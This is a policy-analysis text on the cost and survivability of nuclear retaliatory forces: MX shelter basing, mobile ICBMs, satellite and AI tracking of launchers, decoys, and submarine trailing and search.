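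Because tests would be visible, a treaty could limit the number. SALT II allowed each missile no more than ten warheads in flight tests, but it was due to expire at the end of 1985, about five years before the United States could finish the shelters. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter also asked the Senate to put off ratifying it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), another research body serving Congress, wrote in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* (1981) that shelters would place "a very high premium" on limiting Soviet ICBM warheads. By the CBO's figures, the system would have cost only $26.6 billion if a later treaty had held the Soviet Union to 550 multiple-warhead missiles and 3,900 warheads, a saving of about $4 million for each warhead removed. Critics of the plan warned that Soviet negotiators would know how badly the United States needed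 the limits and could demand a great deal in return.

A favourable ratio might not have discouraged the Soviet Union. Soule and Davison pointed out that the Soviet Union had probably spent more on air defences over the years than the United States had spent on getting its bombers past them. Soviet missile factories were also already running.

### Why half a system protects almost nothing

Half the money buys roughly half the weapons in an ordinary arms purchase, but not in a shelter system, because the first few thousand shelters only absorb warheads the attacker already has. According to Soule and Davison, 2,500 shelters with MX missiles in the same proportion would leave only about 150 surviving warheads. That number rises steeply only after shelters outnumber the warheads available to attack them.

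Costs follow the same pattern. A system that left 500 survivors would cost $30.9 billion, or about $62 million for each surviving warhead. Going from 1,500 survivors to 2,000 would add only $2.9 billion, or less than $6 million each. Soule and Davison therefore called the system "indivisible", meaning that Congress could not cut the number of shelters without endangering the system's whole purpose. Protection would not arrive gradually either. The first shelters would open in 1986, but shelters would not outnumber the Soviet warheads available to attack them until the late 1980s.

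In September 1981 the Reagan administration was reportedly considering a cheaper version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, calculated the effect of an attack by 2,700 accurate Soviet warheads, each with an 85 per cent chance of destroying its target. With two warheads aimed at every shelter, about two missiles (2.25 per cent) would survive. The system would cost $28.7 billion, or more than $14 billion for each surviving missile. The attack would also leave 700 warheads unused, so the Soviet Union could aim two at each of 350 more shelters without buying any more warheads, and those shelters would add no survivors. Medalia concluded that the 900 empty shelters added no protection.

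Supporters saw the small system as a start that the government could later expand or defend with interceptors. Critics replied that it would invite the Soviet Union into an arms race that the United States had shown it was unwilling to run.

The United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire at the shelters. American satellites could count Soviet silos, but SALT II did not limit how many missiles the Soviet Union kept in storage, and one press report put the stockpile at 1,000. If the Soviet Union could fire just 100 extra ten-warhead missiles, it would have about one warhead for every shelter, and the number of American survivors would fall from 1,000 to about 500. The United States could guard against this by building 11,000 shelters, which would still leave 1,000 survivors if the Soviet Union had 4,500 extra warheads. The additional shelters would cost about $14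 billion.

The stored missiles may not have been usable. Launching them would take equipment and training, and preparations in a crisis might prompt the United States to put more bombers and submarines on alert. Even so, the Soviet Union would know exactly how many shelters it had to destroy, while the United States could only estimate how many warheads to expect.

Shelters can be useful even when no missile survives, because they use up warheads that the attacker could otherwise aim at bomber bases or cities. Carter's final plan was for 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters. Medalia calculated that attacking these shelters and the remaining silos would take at least 5,452 accurate warheads, more than the Soviet Union then had.

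### Keeping the missiles hidden

All these calculations assume that the attacker cannot tell a full shelter from an empty one. This is difficult to achieve because an empty shelter has to imitate one holding a missile, which is heavy, gives off heat and noise, disturbs the local magnetic field, and leaks traces of fuel vapour and radiation.

In the design that Soule and Davison priced, every shelter would contain a set of metal rods weighing as much as a missile in its steel canister. A truck would lower a missile into one shelter, pick up the rods and drive on just as heavily loaded. At the following shelters the crew would lower the rods and pull them out again, so that every stop looked like a delivery. The rods and their equipment, called simulators, would include heaters, noise generators and chemicals that imitated rocket fuel. The trucks would carry nuclear material to confuse radiation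 detectors. Empty shelters would draw as much electricity as full ones and, at random times, send messages like those a missile sends when something has broken. Repair crews would then visit the empty shelters and act as if they were repairing a missile.

Carter's version gave each missile its own group of 23 horizontal shelters. The simulators were arches of steel and concrete weighing 500,000 pounds (about 230 tonnes). A truck that stopped at one shelter in a group would stop at all 23, and at each it would either exchange its load or appear to.

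Soule and Davison put the cost of these countermeasures at more than $900 million, which is under 3 per cent of the total and about $170,000 for each empty shelter. That excludes the false visits, which were part of the operating budget and for which they gave no separate figure. A much larger saving came from putting the power supply, electronics and launch gear inside the missile's canister. Each set of this equipment cost about $4.6 million, so fitting one in every shelter might have cost more than $20 billion. Good disguise also let the missiles stay in place until they needed repair, perhaps a few times a year.

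If the disguise failed, the shelters would protect very few missiles. Suppose the Soviet Union learned which 310 shelters were occupied and aimed two warheads at each. Each warhead has about a 17 per cent chance of failing to destroy its target, so both fail about 2.8 per cent of the time, and about nine missiles survive. Soule and Davison assumed that two warheads might interfere with each other, so that the second could explode only if the first never arrived. On that assumption, about 13 missiles survive. Either way, the attack takes 620 warheads instead of 4,440, and the United States keeps 3 or 4 per cent of its missiles instead of about a third.

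To get the same result without knowing where the missiles were, the Soviet Union would have to aim two warheads at each of the 5,500 shelters. That would take about 6,500 more warheads than it had available, which would cost around $52 billion at $8 million each. A way of finding the missiles would therefore save money if it cost less than $52 billion.

Partial knowledge of where the missiles were would also help an attacker. If sensors showed that half the shelters were empty, the attacker could aim its 4,440 warheads at the other 2,750, and the number of surviving missiles would drop from about 100 to fewer than 30. Carter's groups of 23 shelters made empty ones easier to identify, because finding one missile would show that the other 22 shelters in its group were empty.

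Experts disagreed about how long the missiles' locations could be kept secret. Medalia reported that OTA considered the task "the equivalent of a new technology". Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the United States could keep the locations secret through the 1980s, but worried about 20 or 25 years later. Supporters answered that Soviet leaders could never be sure they had found every missile, and that they would be staking their country's survival on it. The Air Force also planned a standing team to hunt for its own missiles and fix whatever gave them away, as the Navy did with its submarines.

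The supporters' answer is somewhat persuasive as an argument about deterrence, but it doesn't address the race to build missiles and shelters. The United States could see new Soviet missile silos and respond with more shelters, but it might have had no warning that a Soviet sensor had started to work.

Hiding the missiles also complicated arms control, because the Soviet Union had to be able to count them without finding them. The Air Force proposed to assemble the missiles in the open and bring them in along one slow railway, so that satellites could count each arrival. Carter's design added roof panels that crews could remove to show that a group of shelters held no more than one missile. The two governments never agreed on whether the shelters were legal. The Soviet Union considered them new fixed launchers, which SALT II prohibited. The United States argued that a shelter could not launch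 anything without the equipment that came with the missile.

### When extra warheads help, and when they attract an attack

The retaliating side can also increase the number of warheads that survive an attack by putting more of them into its existing shelters. An added missile has the same 33 per cent chance of surviving as the others, and it gives the attacker no new aim point. In the CBO case, one more ten-warhead MX adds about 3.3 surviving warheads, and the Soviet Union would need about seven more warheads to offset this gain.

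Bracken estimated that an extra missile would cost $13 million to $17 million. Its canister equipment would raise that to roughly $20 million, not counting the nuclear warheads. Seven Soviet warheads at $8 million each would cost $56 million, about 2.8 times as much. That ratio falls to about 2 if, as Soule and Davison assume, each new MX replaces a missile in a silo, because closing the silo frees the two Soviet warheads aimed at it.

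So extra missiles and extra shelters were about equally good value, as expected in a system the model had already adjusted to the lowest cost. The balance changed as the threat grew, because missiles become cheaper as a factory builds more of them, while each new shelter costs about as much as the last. Against very large Soviet forces, the lowest-cost mix in the model therefore had more missiles in the shelters, even if only a quarter of them survived.

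The number of warheads on each missile also affects how many shelters are needed. Soule and Davison compared the MX with the existing Minuteman III, which carried three warheads and needed only minor changes. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs, carrying 1,650 warheads in all. To keep 1,000 warheads after an attack, it would need 61 per cent of these missiles to survive, which would require 10,300 shelters, compared with 5,500 for the MX.

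The Minuteman system was still cheaper for a surviving force that small, at $30.9 billion, because it reused old missiles and avoided the cost of developing a new one. But to keep 1,500 warheads, it would need 41,800 shelters and cost $109 billion, compared with $37.8 billion for the ten-warhead MX.

Silos remove part of this advantage because the attacker knows where the missile is. The table compares how many warheads an attacker must use against one missile with how many that missile carries. It assumes the attacker uses two warheads against each silo and one against each shelter.

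| Missile and location | Warheads used against it | Warheads it carries | Used per warhead attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-warhead missile in a silo | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Minuteman III in a silo | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| MX in a silo | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| MX in the CBO system | about 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| MX in Carter's system | 23 | 10 | 2.3 |

When the last column is above 1, a first strike uses up more warheads than it threatens. The value is above 1 for a ten-warhead missile in shelters and far below 1 for one in a silo. In an example from Bracken's paper, each side has 150 ten-warhead missiles in 3,450 shelters, at a cost of $25.3 billion. If one side fires all 1,500 of its warheads, it destroys about 520 and has none left, while the other side still has about 980.

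The cost-exchange ratio does not show this danger. In the earlier example of 100 silos with one warhead each, suppose the owner adds a second warhead to every missile at $20 million apiece. This costs $2 billion and doubles the expected number of surviving warheads from 4 to 8. The attacker must add 63 warheads, for about $2.5 billion, to bring the number back to 4. The ratio is about 1.3, so the extra warheads look like a sensible purchase, but each silo destroyed in a first strike now removes two warheads instead of one.

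Making a missile more accurate gives an enemy more reason to attack it first. Two MX warheads aimed at each Soviet silo, or 2,000 to 3,000 in all, could have destroyed more than 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in silos. Soviet leaders who expected a war would therefore have had a strong reason to destroy the MX before it could be launched. Soule and Davison wrote that this incentive would be strongest if the United States put such missiles in vulnerable silos, and weaker if the missiles were harder to destroy.

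### Why the United States dropped the plan

Carter approved the shelter system in September 1979, with the deserts of Nevada and Utah as the preferred site. Two years later, according to Medalia, the system was expected to cost $40.7 billion in 1982 dollars to develop and build, and spending would have to reach $8 billion to $10 billion a year by the mid-1980s. The Air Force said the system would close only 33 square miles to the public.

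The plan relied on a large number of targets, which frightened people who lived nearby. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 per cent of Utahns belonged, asked the government to find an alternative. Its leaders feared a water shortage, an influx of tens of thousands of temporary workers and their families, and a nuclear attack that would nearly wipe out what their people had built. Ranchers, American Indians and environmental groups had similar objections.

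The forecasts had also worsened. OTA estimated that without SALT II limits, the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the shelters by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive an attack, the United States would need 8,250 shelters by 1990 and 12,500 by 1995. It would also have to decide to build them years ahead, because if it built 4,600 and then found that it needed more, the missiles would have no protection until the mid-1990s.

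Ronald Reagan had criticised the plan during his 1980 campaign, apparently because of its cost, its complexity and its effects on the region. On 2 October 1981 he cancelled it, along with the 1,000-shelter version. He argued that the shelters would be as vulnerable as the existing silos, because the United States could not build shelters faster than the Soviet Union could build missiles.

The CBO's figures suggest that American shelter building would have roughly kept pace with Soviet missile deployment. The Soviet Union was deploying about 125 multiple-warhead missiles a year, which carried about 900 warheads with its existing mix of missiles. The United States would have needed about 1,100 new shelters a year to offset them, and it planned to build 900 to 1,100. The Soviet Union would have pulled ahead by switching to ten-warhead missiles, or by dividing their payloads among more warheads,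 unless a treaty prevented it.

The administration kept the missile, and by the end of 1988 the Air Force had put 50 MX missiles, with up to ten warheads each, into old Minuteman silos whose locations the Soviet Union had known for years.

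## Mobile land-based missiles and the cost of finding them

The MX ended up in silos, but in the same years the Air Force was working on a missile that would survive by moving. The small ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman, would weigh no more than about 17 tonnes, compared with roughly 100 for the MX, and carry one or two warheads. Each missile would ride on an armoured truck that moved at random around bases in the American south-west and scattered further on warning of an attack. Even if the Soviet Union knew the number of trucks and their home bases, it would not know where to aim.

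An attacker must either barrage the area or track the truck closely enough to hit it.

### Blasting the whole area

The number of warheads in a barrage is roughly the size of the area divided by the area that one warhead can clear. Evans and Schwalbe (2017), in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces*, give a rule of thumb for the second number. A warhead destroys its target out to a radius, in feet, of

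1,600 × (Y ÷ H)^(1/3)

where Y is the warhead's yield in kilotons and H is the blast pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that the target can withstand. A 500-kiloton warhead would destroy a 30-psi truck, the hardness planned for Midgetman, within about 1,250 metres, which is an area of 4.9 square kilometres. Splitting a missile's payload helps here too, since eight warheads with an eighth of the yield clear about twice as much ground as the single large one.

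The circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so the full formula is

warheads = 1.2 × operating area ÷ lethal area

Suppose 100 trucks roam over 10,000 square kilometres and each warhead can destroy any truck within an area of five square kilometres. Covering the whole area takes 2,400 warheads, which would cost $96 billion at the hypothetical price of $40 million each used earlier. The number of warheads needed does not depend on the number of trucks, so the same barrage would destroy 50 trucks or 500.

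That changes what the retaliating side should buy, because an extra truck becomes cheaper to cancel as more trucks share the same area. Suppose the disarming side has 1,200 warheads, enough to cover half the area, so 50 of the 100 trucks survive. Another truck costs $100 million and adds half a survivor on average. To cancel it, the disarming side must cover another 0.5 per cent of the area, which takes 12 warheads costing $480 million, or 4.8 times the cost of the truck. With 400 trucks in the same area, each explosion destroys four times as many on average, so three warheads cancel the extra truck and the ratio falls to 1.2.

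Adding land avoids this loss of value. To keep covering half the area, the disarming side must spend about $4.8 million on warheads for each square kilometre added. Opening a square kilometre of existing government land to trucks should cost much less.

Evans and Schwalbe applied the formula to the three American ICBM bases, which they assumed had about 64,000 usable square kilometres. Covering that area would take between 10,000 and 45,000 warheads, depending on their yield and the strength of the trucks, but Russia had declared only 1,428 warheads on its ballistic missiles. If the United States fired all 1,770 of its deployed warheads, and each cleared five square kilometres, they would cover about 7,400 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of China's area.

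### What Midgetman would have cost

In June 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the SALT II limits. In *Forgoing SALT*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, Dombey (1986) examined what a larger Soviet force could do to 500 single-warhead Midgetman missiles. The system would cost about $45 billion to buy and operate, or $90 million per missile, in 1987 dollars. Dombey assumed an attack would come without warning, so the trucks carrying the missiles would have less than 30 minutes to scatter.

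If the Soviet Union kept to SALT-type limits, it could aim about 5,500 warheads at the trucks by 1996 and destroy 280 of them. If it expanded to 21,000 warheads, the top of a range the CIA had given Congress, it could use 8,500 and destroy 435. In either case it would use almost 20 warheads for each missile destroyed, and even the 435 would be only about 3 per cent of American warheads.

Both results imply that the trucks would spread over about 22,000 square miles (57,000 square kilometres), and that each Soviet warhead would cover about 2.25 square miles. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs* (1988) gives similar estimates published by Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Aspin counted SS-18 missiles, with ten warheads each. The table gives the warheads needed in both cases. Aspin's figures for 90 per cent are as published, and the rest are calculated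 by proportion.

| Estimate | Dispersal area (square miles) | Warheads to destroy 50% | Warheads to destroy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspin, peacetime patrols | 4,000 | 620 | 1,120 |
| Aspin, with warning | 28,000 | 4,370 | 7,870 |
| CBO, south-western bases | 22,000 | 4,900 | 8,800 |
| CBO, twice the area | 44,000 | 9,800 | 17,600 |

Each warhead in Aspin's estimate covers a larger area than in the other estimate, probably because the largest Soviet missiles carried the most powerful warheads. In both estimates, the number of warheads rises in proportion to the area. Aspin's second case would have required 787 SS-18s, and the Soviet Union had 308.

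Dombey then priced three ways of keeping 250 survivors against the larger Soviet force. Buying 1,436 more missiles for the same bases would cost $73 billion. Putting two warheads on half the original missiles and buying another 593 two-warhead missiles would cost $30 billion. Moving half the force to the land around three Minuteman bases, which would roughly double the dispersal area, would cost at most $2 billion. Stronger armour was a poor option because protecting a truck's electronics beyond about 30 psi was very expensive.

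Dombey did not estimate Soviet costs, but did calculate that 867 ten-warhead MX missiles in existing American silos would cost about $27 billion, or $3.1 million per warhead. At that price the two extremes look like this:

- Doubling the area for $2 billion would force the Soviet Union to add 8,500 warheads, at about $26 billion, to get back to 65 survivors. The ratio is about 13.
- Buying 1,436 more missiles for $73 billion would force it to cover only another tenth of the original area. That takes about 950 warheads, at $2.9 billion, so the ratio is about 0.04.

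The price of a Soviet warhead is a guess, and it excludes any new silos. If each missile needed a new silo, Dombey's figures suggest a cost of about $12.5 million per warhead, which raises the ratios to about 53 and 0.16. This uncertainty does not change the choice. Extra trucks on crowded land mostly put more targets within the blast of warheads the Soviet Union had already paid for.

The United States has never deployed a mobile ICBM, although the Air Force paid for prototypes in the late 1980s. Russia and China have deployed them, and their launchers stay on roads.

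### Aiming at the last sighting

An attacker that has seen a missile truck only has to target the area the truck could have reached since then. If the truck moves at speed v and the attacker last saw it a time T ago, it must be inside a circle of area π(vT)², so doubling the delay quadruples the area. The table assumes that the truck drives across open country at 30 kilometres an hour, and that warheads never fail and each destroy any truck within an area of five square kilometres.

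| Minutes since last sighting | Area to cover (square km) | Warheads needed | Cost at $40 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | $40 million |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | $200 million |
| 10 | 79 | 19 | $760 million |
| 15 | 177 | 42 | $1.7 billion |
| 30 | 707 | 170 | $6.8 billion |

If the truck costs $100 million, the warheads cost more than their target whenever the sighting is more than about three and a half minutes old.

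An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so an attacker that knows a truck's exact location at launch is still in the bottom row of the table. To do better, it must track the truck throughout the flight and send corrections to the warheads. Dombey considered this the only breakthrough that could allow a first strike to destroy Midgetman, and expected it to be extremely difficult and costly. A weapon fired from nearby, such as a missile from a drone overhead, avoids most of the delay.

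Trucks carrying missiles are easier to target if they cannot leave the road, because the search then grows in proportion to the delay instead of its square. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck on a single road could be anywhere along a 20-kilometre stretch after ten minutes. Eight warheads would cover that stretch, because each clears about 2.5 kilometres of road. After half an hour, the attacker would need 24 warheads, compared with 170 if the truck could leave the road. Every junction adds another road to cover, so a dense road network restores some of the protection.

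All of this assumes that the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison during peacetime. Evans and Schwalbe calculated that if the trucks fled as warheads approached, destroying those from one garrison would take 8 to 350 warheads, and destroying those from 15 to 45 garrisons would take 120 to 16,000. For road-bound trucks, the range was about 184 to 8,900. They concluded that survival against a thousand warheads could be "anywhere from zero to outstanding", a range too wide to help a planner much. The result depends on how many minutes of warning the crews get and how many they need to leave.

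An attacker could shorten those minutes by firing from submarines near the coast. Dombey noted that such an attack on the United States in the 1980s would have left about 15 minutes between the first explosions and the arrival of Soviet ICBMs. The United States could have used that time to launch its silo missiles. Fixed and mobile missiles protect each other in this way even if neither is safe alone.

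### The hunt for Scuds in 1991

The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles in wartime failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from trucks that hid by day, drove out to fire, and left within minutes. The US-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq and diverted a large number of aircraft to the search. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Crews saw missiles rising on 42 occasions but could locate the launcher well enough to drop a weapon on only eight. Some of the attacks were on decoys or ordinary trucks.

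Each Scud launch showed the attacker exactly where the launcher was, but that information lost its value within minutes. The Scuds also carried conventional warheads, so missing a launcher meant another conventional attack. In a nuclear first strike, the attacker has to find launchers before they fire, while they are still and silent. However, American intelligence apparently tracked Soviet mobile missiles during the Cold War better than the Scud hunt would suggest.

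### Lieber and Press's case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press argue that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to what the United States could do today. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article in *International Security*, lists the changes since 1991. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, drones can stay over an area for many hours, and ground sensors can work without operators. Together these collect more kinds of signal, and computers can process the results and pass them to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press conclude that states can no longer take concealment for granted, although they accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge.

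Their evidence for this comes from a map of North Korea's roads, which they used to work out how much ground various sensors could watch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports their calculation that radar satellites would pass over the roads about every 24 minutes, with drones adding to the coverage. In that time, a truck crossing open country at 30 kilometres an hour can go 12 kilometres, and covering the circle it could have reached would take about 110 warheads. If the truck were on a single road at 60 kilometres an hour, it would take about 19. The satellites would therefore mainly be used to direct the drones, and the case for a successful attack depends on drones that can follow a truck continuously.

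That is plausible against a small country with weak air defences. It is much less plausible against China, which is about 80 times as large as North Korea, or Russia, which is larger still, because drones would have to cross well-defended airspace and stay there. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but pointed out that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that their results do not apply directly to such countries. Readers could therefore overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. Ludvik still agrees with them about the direction of change. He expects that great powers can keep their forces safe if they are willing to pay, but that smaller nuclear states may not be able to.

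Horowitz and colleagues write that machine learning could help analysts search huge amounts of data for launchers, but that a disarming strike would require locating every launcher in real time. A system that found 95 of 100 launchers, a great success in a conventional war, would still leave five missiles able to retaliate in a nuclear one.

American forces now have to hide mobile missiles as well as find them. The US Army and Marine Corps have set up units that would fire missiles at ships from trucks in the Pacific. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether those trucks could survive in the face of Chinese surveillance.

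### How many satellites it would take

A satellite in low orbit sees any one place for only a few minutes before it passes over the horizon, so continuous tracking needs many satellites. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system called Space Radar could keep track of China's DF-31 missile trucks. Even so, Li concluded that the trucks were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large.

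*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, goes further by simulating the whole attack. It designs several networks of radar satellites and uses Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials) to estimate how often each would detect a launcher. It then models the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and lays a pattern of explosions over the area where the launcher could be. Using real nuclear forces as a guide, it tests attacks on an opponent of equal strength and on a weaker one.

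Tracking mobile missiles with space-based radar takes at least 50 satellites, and more in some conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that several cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat such a network. On that evidence, space-based radar is unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable.

Pimpale is less reassuring, and argues that satellites combined with AI image analysis could find most launchers even after they dispersed. The two disagree more about the countermeasures, which Pimpale also expects defenders to build, than about the satellites.

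### Ways of breaking the track

Camouflage that hides a launcher from cameras may not hide it from radar. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) describes an awning that North Korea built over a dock at its Sinpo shipyard. Ordinary satellite images showed only the awning, but a commercial radar satellite detected an experimental missile submarine and a test barge underneath. Radar does not pass through sheet metal, so a metal awning might have hidden them. The owner has to know which sensors it is hiding from, and a new sensor can defeat years of camouflage work without warning.

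Tunnels block every sensor that needs a line of sight. At Sangnam-ni, a North Korean missile base, CSIS, a research institute in Washington, identified a hardened shelter that launchers can drive through and what analysts believe is an underground facility. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* argues that satellites can detect the digging from piles of debris, power lines and any road strong enough to bear a launcher. If satellites track a launcher into a tunnel with one entrance, the attacker knows exactly where it is, as with a missile in a silo. If the tunnel has several exits, the attacker can lose track of the launcher unless it watches or destroys every one.

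Some countermeasures work against the radar. A satellite has to pick up a faint echo from the ground, and a transmitter on the same frequency can drown it out. Jamming shows that something nearby is worth hiding, so the owner also needs jammers in places with no launchers. Radars that detect vehicles by their movement also lose a truck when it stops. Stopping costs nothing, but it leaves the truck a fixed target if another sensor finds it.

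Inside Science, a news service, reported that the amount of satellite data is also one of the difficulties in finding North Korean launchers. Suppose 100 missile trucks share the roads with 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and the attacker's software recognises 99 per cent of the missile trucks but also mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for them. It will report about 1,100 targets, of which about 1,000 are false. Aiming two warheads at each would take about 2,200, more than the United States has deployed. If the software mistook only 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles for missile trucks, the attacker would need about 400 warheads.

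A second look with a different sensor would also remove many of the errors, but the trucks keep moving while the analysts check.

The retaliating side can also deliberately make mistakes more likely. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that opponents could trick neural networks, the software that usually does this work, into misidentifying false images with high confidence, or could corrupt the examples from which the networks learn. Training can make the networks harder to trick, but researchers knew of no complete fix at the time.

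### The price of one more truck or decoy

Once a satellite network can follow 100 missile trucks, it can follow 110 at almost no extra cost. The number of satellites needed depends on how often they must pass over each place, not on how many trucks are there. Spreading the trucks over more land doesn't add much to the cost either, since the satellites circle the whole Earth and already pass over the rest of the country. But each drone watches a limited area, so covering a larger territory takes more drones.

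The network is therefore what Phipps and Karp called a price of admission. If MacDonald's "few hundred billion" means $300 billion, that is more than $2 billion for each of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers. At the invented price of $100 million per launcher, the whole fleet would cost about $13 billion. Hiding the missiles would cost far less in total than finding them, and a government might reasonably decide never to start building the network. The bill would be lower if the satellites also served its army and navy, or if AI cut manufacturing costs.

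If the government builds the network and it works, the trucks lose most of their advantage, because the disarming side then needs only weapons. If it aims two warheads at each truck, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of success, an extra truck is worth as much as an extra silo in the earlier example, and the ratio is 1.3.

A decoy that looks like a missile truck to the attacker's sensors is a better purchase than another truck, because it adds an aim point without the price of a missile. Suppose a convincing decoy costs $5 million. To have the same effect on the real trucks, the attacker must spend two more warheads, or $80 million, which is 16 times the cost of the decoy. If the sensors can distinguish some of the decoys from real trucks, the ratio drops in proportion. The ratio also depends on the attacker's choice of weapon. Ludvik notes that governments that considered destroying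 an enemy's nuclear weapons in past crises strongly preferred to use conventional weapons. A drone already overhead might fire a missile costing $1 million.

| Share of decoys that fool the sensors | Ratio against $40 million warheads | Ratio against $1 million missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The last column leaves out the cost of the drones and of getting them past air defences, which could be most of the total cost against a large country. Where drones can get through, a $5 million decoy is not worth its price, and a decoy would have to be much cheaper to be worth buying. An inflatable dummy that fools a camera may cost a few thousand dollars, but it doesn't give off the heat of a running engine.

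A single new sensor could expose every decoy of one design, a weakness decoys share with the empty MX shelters. A thousand such decoys would cost $5 billion and force the attacker to buy 2,000 more warheads for $80 billion. If a sensor that exposed them all cost $10 billion, the attacker would buy that instead, and the ratio of its cost to the retaliating side's would fall from 16 to 2. With 4,000 decoys the ratio would be 0.5, because the price of the sensor does not rise with the number of decoys. The retaliating side would do better with several designs that imitate a launcher in different ways, so that no single sensor could expose them all, even though developing each design and building it in small numbers would cost more.

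## Submarine patrols and the cost of tracking them

A missile truck has to hide from satellites, but light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so the main way to find a submerged submarine is to listen for it. Attack submarines do much of the listening. They carry torpedoes and hunt other vessels, including ballistic-missile submarines (missile boats for short).

A country that keeps retaliatory missiles on submarines pays for boats, crews, quiet machinery and days at sea. To disarm it, an attacker has to pay for sensors to detect the boats, vessels to follow them, and weapons close enough to sink them all at almost the same moment.

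### What one patrol costs

A missile submarine spends much of its life in port. After each patrol it needs repairs and supplies, and its crew needs rest and training. It also periodically goes into dock for an overhaul that can last years. A navy that wants one boat always on patrol therefore needs a second preparing to relieve it and a third under repair. Three is the minimum, and with only three, a fault in the relief boat can interrupt the patrols. Britain and France each have four.

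The American fleet has a similar proportion, with about three boats for each one that is in its patrol area and ready to fire.

The US Navy estimated in its 2025 budget request that 12 Columbia-class missile submarines would cost about $126 billion to buy, or $10.5 billion each. The British government has budgeted £31 billion for four Dreadnought-class boats and holds another £10 billion in reserve, or about £8 billion to £10 billion a boat.

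Keeping one more American boat in position would therefore cost about $30 billion, before missiles, warheads and crews. A Columbia-class boat will have 16 missile tubes and, at today's loading, would carry about 70 warheads. That is roughly $430 million for each warhead kept ready at sea. The silos in the invented example cost $100 million per warhead, but only 4 per cent of them survived, so each surviving warhead cost $2.5 billion, which makes submarines cheaper as long as nobody can find them.

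Navies accept the risk of losing 70 warheads at once because each boat needs a reactor, a hull and a crew no matter how few missiles it carries.

### Following a boat from port

The easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it from its home port, according to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*, a chapter on the American fleet. An attack submarine waits outside the harbour and follows the missile boat using passive sonar, which listens without making any sound. American crews did this to Soviet boats during the Cold War.

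The chapter estimates that building three attack submarines a year would cost the United States roughly $13 billion annually, or about $4.3 billion per submarine. Because attack submarines also need repairs and relief, the navy may have to own three to keep one constantly behind a target. If so, each trail costs $13 billion. At American prices, the retaliating side would have spent $30 billion to keep the targeted missile boat on patrol, so the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.43. If two attack submarines follow each boat, in case one loses contact, the ratio is about 0.87. If Chinese missile boats cost a third as much as American ones, those ratios would be 1.3 and 2.6.

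Building more missile boats is a poor answer to an enemy that can trail them, unless the boats are cheap. But the enemy may run out of submarines before it runs out of money. If five Chinese and five Russian missile boats were at sea for months, following each with one attack submarine would take 10 on station and a fleet of 30. Following each with two would take a fleet of 60. The United States has about 50. Hoover estimates that 40 of them should be deployable but that 30 usually are, because of a repair backlog. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would also need those submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

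Weapons are a smaller problem, since the United States holds an estimated 1,000 to 1,500 heavy torpedoes. Reliability is a harder problem, because if each of ten trails has a 90 per cent chance of holding on the day of the attack, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent.

Trailing has also become harder. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. The follower has to manoeuvre to work out where its target is, so it must be able to move faster than the missile boat while staying quiet. American submarines could do this against Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Modern boats are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

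### Searching for boats already at sea

If the missile boats have left port without a follower, the disarming side has to search for them. Stefanick calculates how long this would take for five boats hiding in three million square kilometres, roughly the size of the waters where either Russia or China is thought to keep its boats. The calculation makes several assumptions that help the hunter:

- The United States sends ten attack submarines and knows which fifth of the area each missile boat is in, so two hunters search each 600,000 square kilometres.
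- A hunter always detects a boat within 10 kilometres and never raises a false alarm.
- Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it searches a strip 20 kilometres wide and covers 200 square kilometres an hour.
- Nobody interferes with the hunters.

Two hunters together cover 400 square kilometres an hour and need 1,500 hours, or 63 days, to search their area once. If the missile boats stayed still, one search would be enough to find all five.

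A moving boat can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. Its chance of being found by time t is then

1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the 63 days needed to cover the area once. That chance is 63 per cent after 63 days and reaches 95 per cent only after about 180. Even then, the probability of having found all five boats is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77 per cent. After 60 days it is only about 10 per cent.

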